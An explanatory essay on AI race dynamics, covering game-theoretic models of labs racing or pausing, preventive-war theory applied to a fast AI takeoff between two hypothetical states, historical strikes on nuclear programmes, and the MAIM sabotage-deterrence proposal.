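In the models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu, disclosure reveals how capable a rival is. Disclosure could also reveal whether the rival has stopped or slowed down. Arden might hurry if it learns that Belmar is only a month behind, but learning that Belmar has stopped could let it stop too.

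*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies, each of which chooses when to stop for good. Either company raises the risk of disaster for as long as it continues. Beyond a certain level of risk, a company whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past that level, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too.

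If a company takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, the rival achieves little by stopping alone. An endless race can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its behaviour alone, and in such a race disaster is eventually certain. If detection is fast enough, both companies eventually stop in every equilibrium.

Faster detection can still cause trouble when the companies only partly trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company thinks its rival may be one that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With a moderate amount, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring then means each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, but if both wait, neither stops early. Still faster monitoring makes an early stop possible again. A treaty that improved inspections only a little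 could therefore do harm, even if larger improvements would help.

Stopping is permanent in that model. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, where 1 is the fastest pace at which a company can improve its AI. There is no risk until the best AI gets ahead of safety. A company's profits grow at rate α (alpha) with its own capability and shrink at rate β (beta) with its rival's. Whether the companies race or keep pace with safety depends on the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disasters would occur during a race:

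| Hazard | What the companies can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race, but not keep pace with safety permanently |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either race or keep pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keep pace with safety, but not always race |

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies do better if they keep pace with safety, but neither can achieve this alone. In one example with that hazard, if the leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start.

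Fudenberg and Koh then let each company hide its internal models for a fixed time before deploying them. Between the cutoffs, restraint can last only if this delay is short enough. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, the longest delay that allows restraint is about 0.6 of the time a company racing at full speed needs to advance by one unit of capability. Racing in secret for that long would give a company a lead that raised its profits about 36 per cent above those of a company with no lead. The values are arbitrary, so the delay cannot be converted into months.

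The result supports letting outside evaluators track internal models, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example. Regular reporting would shorten the delay more reliably than a single investigation like the one at Anthropic.

A fast takeoff could make even immediate reporting insufficient. In the model, a faster takeoff would correspond to a higher maximum speed of AI progress. If that speed doubles while safety research continues at its old pace, the lower cutoff triples from 0.5 to 1.5. The companies can then sustain restraint only if the hazard also rises, from 0.9 to at least 1.5. Below that level, showing each other their internal models would not help, because either company could gain by racing even if its rival saw everything it did.

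## When a falling-behind state has reason to attack

Most of these models let Belmar respond to Arden's lead only by racing or holding back, but Belmar could also attack. War damages both sides, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Theories of war are attempts to explain why states sometimes fail to reach one.

The political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations for why rational states go to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which Owen Cotton-Barratt summarises in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. States may be unable to make promises that will bind them later. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, so that each side expects to win. Or they may want something they cannot divide, though Fearon and Cotton-Barratt both consider this less important. Takeoff speed matters most for the first explanation, the inability to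 make binding promises.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a state that is strong now but will soon be weaker. It could use its strength now to secure a good settlement. To prevent that, its rival must promise it at least as much over the coming years. But the rival will want to break the promise once it has become stronger, and it will do so if the shift in power is large and rapid enough. The declining state foresees this, so it fights while it is still strong.

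Belmar can have reason to attack even though it is already behind in AI, because its armed forces can still fight Arden's on roughly equal terms but may soon be unable to.

### A slow shift and a fast one

Suppose Arden and Belmar dispute a territory that yields 5 units of value a year. Both value each year's yield 5 per cent less than the previous year's, so the territory is worth 100 in total. If they fought a war, the winner would keep the territory permanently, and each side would lose 20 units of value in the fighting. If each state has an even chance of winning, war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both prefer any lasting division that gives each more than 30.

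Now suppose Arden's AI will cut Belmar's chance of winning from 50 to 20 per cent, and that in peacetime each state's yearly share matches its current chance of winning a war. Belmar has reason to attack when

D × (p₁ − p₂) × V > C

Here p₁ and p₂ are Belmar's chances of winning before and after the shift, V is the value of the territory, and C is what Belmar would lose by fighting now. The discount D, between 0 and 1, is smaller for a slower shift because Belmar then keeps more of its share for longer. The left-hand side is Belmar's loss from waiting.

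| Length of the shift | D | Belmar's loss from waiting | Result if war costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 | 28.5 | Belmar attacks |
| 10 years | 0.76 | 22.9 | Belmar attacks unless Arden makes small concessions |
| 20 years | 0.61 | 18.3 | Belmar waits |

In the ten-year case, Arden can keep the peace by giving Belmar about 3 extra units over the first two years, while Belmar is still strong enough to punish a broken promise. In the one-year case, Belmar would need 8.5 extra units. The territory yields only 5 this year and half of that is already Belmar's, so Arden can add no more than 2.5. Arden could promise the rest for later, but by next year a war would be worth nothing to Belmar, so Arden would have no reason to keep that promise.

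Arden could avoid this problem by giving up something it cannot take back. Cotton-Barratt suggests an early agreement between states on how to share both the power and the material benefits that come from AI, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. In the one-year case, such an agreement would have to leave Belmar strong enough to enforce it after the takeoff.

### When Belmar cannot see the shift coming

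The example so far assumes that Belmar knows the shift is coming. If Belmar thinks Arden's takeoff might leave the military balance unchanged, its expected loss in the one-year case is 28.5 multiplied by the probability of the shift. That exceeds 20 only if Belmar thinks the shift is more than about 70 per cent likely. Uncertainty can therefore prevent a war that would otherwise happen. *Peaceful Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which states must estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but less often than in older models in which states know what is coming.

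Uncertainty can also lead Belmar to attack sooner, because it might miss its chance while waiting for evidence. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that the shift is coming. Attacking now means a loss of 20, while never attacking means an expected loss of 22.8. Belmar could also wait and attack only if it finds clear evidence, which is the best choice if it has at least a 41 per cent chance of seeing that evidence in time. If the chance is lower, Belmar does better to attack at once, so poor intelligence can hasten an attack by a government that is convinced of the danger. But if Belmar were only 50 per cent sure of the shift, attacking at once would be the worst choice however poor its intelligence, and poor intelligence would make it less likely to attack at all.

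In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) add that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, rather than from ordinary economic growth. In their model, if a rival can see these investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making them, and peace prevails. If the rival might miss them, the state may try to become stronger in secret and reveal its strength only when it is too late to respond. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. In the one-year example, Arden gains 28.5 if Belmar notices nothing and loses 20 if Belmar notices and attacks. Ignoring the cost of the project, Arden gains on average from a secret attempt as long as the chance of detection is below about 59 per cent.

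AI development resembles both kinds of shift. Companies build data centres for commercial reasons, and Belmar can see the buildings. Handing the research over to AI is a separate decision, and a developer could do it in the same buildings without any visible change. Even if Arden had decided against doing so, it might struggle to prove that to Belmar.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence. Unless the two reach a deal, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Waiting avoids a war over a programme that may stall. But both the programme's progress and the watching state's discovery of it depend partly on chance, so the rival may get the weapon by surprise, or the watching state may start a war by mistake. In the model, no war occurs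 once the rival has the weapon, because both states then prefer a new bargain to fighting. The watching state therefore has a limited time in which to attack, and cannot be sure when that time will end.

Mistaken attacks can easily arise. Suppose Belmar thinks the shift is 50 per cent likely. It has a test that never misses a real shift but gives a false alarm in 38 per cent of cases without one, the rate that Ho and colleagues found for their method of detecting faster AI progress. An alarm raises Belmar's estimate to 72 per cent, just enough to justify an attack, and more than a quarter of such attacks would be mistakes. If an attack reduced Belmar's payoff by 10 instead of 20, Belmar would need to be only 35 per cent sure. A means of attack that reduced the payoff less would therefore make mistaken attacks more likely.

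Bas and Coe warn that sabotage, better intelligence and better means of attack can discourage one state from seeking nuclear weapons while encouraging another, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*.

Waiting until the danger is imminent is harder with AI than with a bomb. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that AI progress has no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. On the fast path described earlier, Belmar would confirm the acceleration only about five months before progress reached ten times its starting pace, even if it could test Arden's internal models. It would have to plan and carry out any attack in those five months.

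Belmar may also be unsure what Arden wants. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that can respond to this doubt with limited containment short of war. Containment gives a hostile rising state less to gain by pretending to be friendly, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. Even when the shift in power is large, preventive war is rational in this model only if the declining state knows that the rising state's goals conflict with its own. But Arden would need time to show its intentions, and a fast takeoff would leave it very little.

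### What raises the odds of an attack over AI

In a RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied the theory of preventive war to AGI. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables they consider most important, most of which have a counterpart in the worked example.

| Variable in the study | Where it appears in the example |
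|---|---|
| Nature of the expected shift in power | The fall from p₁ to p₂, and how long it takes |
| Effectiveness of the ways to prevent it | The example assumes that the war settles the dispute |
| Costs of those ways | C |
| How inevitable conflict with the rival seems | The assumption that Arden will use its new strength |

The study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states may feel they have time to catch up. The pressure to attack depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly expected a fast takeoff would feel the same pressure as one that was right.

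Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but conclude that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader has less to fear, but it too faces a shift in power if its rival is catching up. Suppose AGI has given Arden an 80 per cent chance of winning and reduced its losses from war to 10. If Belmar will restore the balance within a year, Arden would lose 28.5 by waiting, nearly three times what it would lose by fighting. Arden would also have seen what AGI can do, while Belmar would have had to rely on a forecast if it had attacked to prevent the monopoly.

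Cotton-Barratt describes further ways in which takeoff could lead to war. If new technology favoured attackers, even a state that was clearly ahead might strike to stop its rival from developing something dangerous. If governments expected a technology that could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, some might have reason to fight before it arrived. A state with a secret advantage might also be unable to prove it with a small demonstration, because its rival would learn from the demonstration and adapt. Without that proof, the rival would keep overestimating its own chances.

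Leaders may also misjudge a rapidly changing situation. Cotton-Barratt suggests they might reject a workable settlement while holding out for one they wrongly think is fair. Dictators might come to hope that AI would let them rule without human supporters, whose opposition now helps keep them from nuclear war. Even democratic leaders might stop expecting elections to decide their future. The worked example leaves all of this out because it assumes each government correctly weighs the costs and benefits for its whole country.

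### Whether doubt makes war less likely

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which rivals cannot tell how much progress each has made. A faster and more transparent race might then be safer, because the rivals would reach a shared understanding of the risks sooner. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

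Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect uncertainty to discourage drastic action, because a country that gained a temporary lead would not know how large the lead was or how long it would last. They also expect the United States and China to reach major milestones at almost the same time. That is less reassuring in a fast takeoff, when even a short lead can matter.

In an earlier RAND paper, whose abstract appears in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, Karl Mueller says that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. The worked example suggests that the effect depends on what leaders already believed. Greater clarity, which Kreps favours, makes an attack less likely if it shows that a feared takeoff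 will be slow, but removes the doubt holding Belmar back if it shows that the takeoff will be fast and decisive.

### Nuclear retaliation

The best argument against a preventive attack is that both sides may have nuclear weapons. Suppose an attack on Arden carries a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war in which Belmar would lose 1,000 units, ten times the value of the territory. Belmar's expected loss from attacking then rises from 20 to 70, far above the 28.5 it loses by waiting.

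Belmar's own nuclear weapons also limit what it can lose. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner safely invade a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces protect it well against invasion. Fearon writes that an intense conflict between nuclear-armed states works like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk. The state that cares more about the outcome can bid higher, even if its army is weaker.

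AGI would change this only if it allowed either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. A state facing a much better missile defence could use decoys, put weapons on the seabed or smuggle small devices into its enemy's country.

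Fearon accepts that improvements in first-strike capability could still cause dangerous arms races. He also thinks that mutual fear during a crisis is a more likely route to nuclear war than a planned first strike. Takeoff speed matters because countermeasures take time. Arden needs time too, because turning its AI's ideas into weapons requires factories and trained forces. Cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons could come sooner. Fearon proposes isolating those systems more thoroughly from outside networks, which Belmar can do before it knows how fast takeoff will be.

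A commentary from the research institute LawAI warns that if AGI did threaten nuclear deterrence, states would take great risks to preserve it. Belmar would then have a reason to attack before it lost the use of its nuclear weapons. The RAND study on preventive attack also suggests that leaders might "roll the iron dice" and attack despite their fear of nuclear war. They might do so if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. Leaders who think defeat would be as bad as nuclear war could prefer a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war to a 10 per cent risk of defeat.

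### Whether a strike would stop the takeoff

Even a strike that avoided retaliation might achieve little. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify war. The RAND study recommends spreading data centres out, strengthening them and building spares, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

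An attack that only delays Arden is usually worth much less to Belmar than one that stops it. In the one-year example, postponing the shift by a year saves Belmar about 1.4 units, compared with 28.5 for preventing it. The exception is a delay longer than Arden's lead. If Arden is eight months ahead and the strike delays it by a year, Belmar may reach takeoff first. A follower close behind therefore has more to gain from a temporary disruption than one far behind. But after such a strike, Arden would be the one falling behind and would have the same reason to attack Belmar.

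Small attacks are harder to deter. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI targets cost very little, so even a tiny chance of success might tempt a government. A cyberattack or sabotage might also be anonymous, unlike a missile attack on American data centres. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear retaliation, though an attack small enough to hide may do less damage. Such an attack could still lead to a larger war if the victim identified the attacker.

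### Leaders who do not expect a decisive lead

None of these pressures arises if leaders doubt that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI progress matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress, which he expects outsiders to find hard to predict or monitor. China might prefer to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it, expecting to put it to better use. An attack would then destroy the research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

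Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought it would then take more than a few years to spread widely through economies and armed forces. That date now looks late, since several of the forecasts described earlier put AI that matches the best human researchers before 2030. How quickly AGI spreads matters more for war, because a lead in AI shifts military power only when armed forces can use it.

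According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential figures in China are more likely than those in the US to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. IAPS still expects China to follow American progress closely, because American developers probably cannot keep it secret. If the doubters are wrong, Chinese leaders might therefore find out while they still have time to act.

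American strategists disagree about how far the United States should prepare to attack a Chinese AGI project. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and power. Yet it urges American policymakers to run a simulation of when and how they might act against a Chinese project. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) says the report was widely criticized for suggesting such strikes.

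Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival already feels insecure. But he thinks the American government has little influence over such claims, because AI companies have strong reasons to make them when seeking investment.

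## What past weapons races and preventive strikes show

Governments have often overestimated or underestimated a rival's progress towards a decisive weapon and acted on the mistake. The United States made both mistakes about Iraq within about a decade. The best-documented cases involve nuclear weapons and missiles.

### Racing against a German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would be the first to build an atomic bomb. That fear was a major reason for the Manhattan Project. But the German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. By 1945 Germany still had no reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

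The Allies also attacked the German programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes their strikes on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German reactor research. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and delayed production by a few months. In 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water away from the plant. The Allies thought they were attacking the main bottleneck of a rival bomb project, but that project was far from producing a bomb.

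In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that there was no German bomb, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945. In the race models described earlier, a leader that learns it is far ahead can be more careful. But the Manhattan Project had by then acquired another purpose, and Arden's project might do the same.

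### The Soviet bomb and the missile gap

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecasts. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later.

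The analysts relied mainly on estimates of how much uranium ore the Soviet Union had. Prewar geological surveys suggested that it had little, and the United States and Britain had bought up the best foreign sources. But from late 1946 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons of calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The analysts calculated that this was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They concluded that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore for such a programme, when they should have doubted their ore estimate.

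A July 1949 status report, published by the National Security Archive, mentions signs that the Soviet Union had completed a plant for extracting plutonium. The report suggests that the evidence might have been misread, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. It keeps mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb.

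American experience also misled the analysts about the pace of Soviet work. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best reached the stage the Manhattan Project had reached in December 1942, and would advance no faster from there than the Project had. Steury points out that they ignored what the Soviets had gained from spies, German scientists and published American research, and from knowing for certain that a bomb would work. Arden could make the same mistake if it estimated its lead time from its own past pace, because Belmar can copy methods that Arden had to discover.

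If the United States had planned to attack only once a Soviet bomb seemed imminent, as the watching state does in Bas and Coe's model, it would have missed its chance. It responded to the Soviet test by speeding up its own programme, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

Within ten years, American analysts were overestimating Soviet progress. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In early 1960, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the "missile gap". In September 1961, using satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four,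 and the United States was ahead.

The early forecasts had relied heavily on how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but the factories were producing far fewer. Belmar would make a similar mistake if it counted Arden's chips and assumed all of them were running automated research. Even after the correction, the Kennedy administration continued its build-up and planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders now faced a real gap, which historians often give as one reason they sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

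### China in 1963 and 1964

American officials knew that China was trying to build a bomb, but their forecasts of when it would first test one kept changing. The forecasts in the table come from two collections of declassified documents, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) and *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014).

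| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Chinese test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Possibly 1963 |
| February 1961 (Air Force) | Possibly late 1961 |
| Early 1962 | After 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Possibly by early 1964 |
| 26 August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964, seven weeks after the last of these forecasts. By August, satellite photographs had shown a test site being prepared at Lop Nur, but analysts could not work out where China would have got enough plutonium. The bomb turned out to use enriched uranium. The analysts knew about China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but did not believe it had been running long enough to supply a bomb.

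Meanwhile, officials had been discussing an attack. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, described options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear strikes on the Chinese facilities. That December they advised that bombing was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Another option was to send saboteurs from Taiwan. Officials also hoped for Soviet help. The head of the American arms control agency thought China could be handled with that help, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities".

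The State Department's main expert on the question argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. In *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Johnson (1964) estimated that bombing would stop production for four or five years at best, after which the United States might have to bomb again under worse conditions. A more lasting effect would have required destroying the research laboratories and probably killing the scientists. But photographs might not reveal every reactor, and they could not identify laboratories, which need not look different from other buildings.

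Johnson also thought that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify the risk, because China would remain far weaker than the United States and would still fear its own destruction. A Pentagon office disagreed and warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Johnson's more cautious view prevailed, and Burr considers it more accurate.

By September 1964, the date of China's first nuclear test hardly mattered to American policy. *Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon* (McCone, 1964) records that Secretary of State Dean Rusk knew of no political action he would take if told the date. The same day, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack, though they remained interested in joint action with Moscow. Washington got the timing wrong until the end, but its decision on whether to attack depended on how dangerous it thought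 a nuclear-armed China would be. Belmar could similarly hold back if it doubted that a lead in AI would be decisive.

### Whether the Osirak strike slowed Iraq

Israel destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs". France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for inspecting it.

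Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the strike on Osiraq substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that Iraq had no weapons programme before the attack. The attack led it to start a secret one, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult route to a bomb. Although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991, ten years after the strike.

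In the strike's favour, Iraq lost its main foreign supplier as well as the reactor, because France refused to go on helping its nuclear programme afterwards. The strike probably gained Israel time if Saddam Hussein would have sought a bomb anyway. But if he would otherwise have done so much later or not at all, the strike helped to create the danger it was meant to prevent. An attack on Arden's data centres could have a similar effect if it turned a commercial project into a secret military one with far more government money.

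### Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025

The United States and its allies bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 but missed some because they did not know about them. After the war, inspectors found a much larger nuclear programme than Western governments had expected. That surprise probably made analysts more willing to believe, years later, that Iraq was hiding another one.

In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could probably build a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad. Part of the evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which most of the intelligence agencies thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes were more likely to be for conventional rockets.

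The United States led an invasion of Iraq in March 2003, after UN inspectors had reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Even inspectors inside the country could not persuade the US government, which expected Iraq to hide its weapons. If Belmar expects deception, Arden may find it just as hard to prove that its takeoff has not begun.

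In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though Iran had enriched uranium close to the level a weapon needs. Israel's government argued that Iran could have a bomb within months and attacked on 13 June. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan. China's Foreign Ministry condemned the U.S. attack on sites under IAEA safeguards (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2025).

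An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, but in July a Pentagon spokesman said it was up to two years. The delay depended heavily on whether Iran still had its stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because it had already done most of the work of enriching that uranium to weapons grade. Inspectors could no longer verify where the stockpile was.

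The United States and Israel struck Iranian nuclear sites again in 2026. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities* (2026) lists the Arak heavy-water plant and the Khondab reactor among the targets. Neither was among the three sites the United States bombed in June 2025, so the new strikes do not show that Iran had rebuilt those sites. But they make it harder to tell how long the first strikes alone would have delayed Iran. Bombing also resumed within a year, which fits Johnson's warning that one attack might lead to another.

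### What predicted an attack on a nuclear programme

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for patterns across many such cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically what made this more likely. They found three main predictors:

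- The two states had already fought each other.
- The state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.
- The two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

The evidence for the first predictor, earlier fighting, is fairly strong. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, other researchers reran this part of the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result. This confirmed the calculation but did not test the finding on new cases. The estimated effect is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. Earlier fighting therefore almost certainly matters in this model, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

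Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the threat of retaliation nor the prospect of international condemnation deterred states, but individual cases suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann's survey reports that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. India decided not to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. The findings may differ because the study groups states that attacked with states that only considered it, so a government that planned an attack and then dropped it out of fear would count as undeterred.

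Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their results to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012). They thought an attack was less likely than news coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had openly fought a war with Iran. They also expected an attack to achieve little, since Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones and had the expertise to rebuild. Israel and Iran fired missiles at each other in 2024, and Israel attacked the nuclear sites the next year. This fits the finding about earlier fighting, though one case is weak support.

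The United States and China fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China's government is autocratic. All three predictors therefore apply to an American attack on a Chinese AI project, but only the first two apply to a Chinese attack on an American one. However, the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, and China has had them since 1964.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

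Nuclear programmes leave physical traces, such as ore shipments, reactors and fallout from tests. The United States detected the 1949 Soviet test because it had begun routine monitoring that spring, according to documents at the National Security Archive. A better training algorithm leaves no comparable trace. AI research therefore resembles the Chinese laboratories that Johnson thought nobody could identify from photographs. Developers can also copy a model to another site, which Iraq could not do with its Osirak reactor.

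But outsiders can learn things about AI that they could not learn about Stalin's bomb, because they can test released models, read published research and talk to people who have worked at the leading companies. They can learn less about internal models this way. Since analysts misjudged nuclear programmes even when they had physical evidence, Belmar should expect large errors in its estimates of Arden's progress.

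The number of independent cases is also small. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and 2007 on nuclear facilities in states without nuclear weapons, but they affected only four programmes, those of Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime attacks up to 2012, both by Israel. A pattern in so few cases may depend heavily on Israel's particular situation.

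The surviving records are also biased, because they omit programmes that stayed hidden and attacks that a government discussed only in private. Historians know a great deal about American deliberations over China because the United States released many of the documents. Even so, Burr and Richelson could not find a 1963 military study of covert action against the Chinese programme and did not know whether a copy had survived. More secretive governments may have considered many attacks that outsiders don't know about.

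Most of the targets were also much weaker than the United States or China is today. The peacetime strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each destroyed the main facility of a programme that was not close to a bomb. Most proposed attacks on stronger opponents never took place. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders considered bombing China's nuclear facilities during a border conflict in 1969. One exception is Iraq, which fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 although Israel already had nuclear weapons. The missiles missed, and Iraq was already at war with a US-led coalition.

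## Deterrence by threatened sabotage, and the defensive alternatives

The United States and China could each hurt an attacker far more than Iraq or Syria could, so attacking either country's AI projects would be much riskier than those strikes were. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of limited attacks could still keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which should deter states from trying.

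MAIM is both a forecast that rivals will threaten sabotage whatever anyone advises and a recommendation that governments make those threats more predictable. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal doesn't clearly separate the two. The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is wrong, because states might sabotage each other's projects without making anyone safer.

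### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors start with superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop weapons that nobody could resist, and because of the commitment problem, other states could not rely on its promises of restraint. If its developers lost control of the AI, other states would be in danger too. Belmar therefore has reason to stop Arden's project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

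The possible responses, in order of escalation, are espionage, covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder ones gives Arden a chance to back down.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. But Hendrycks and Khoja explain in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. Belmar would disable the project before it became dangerous, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme.

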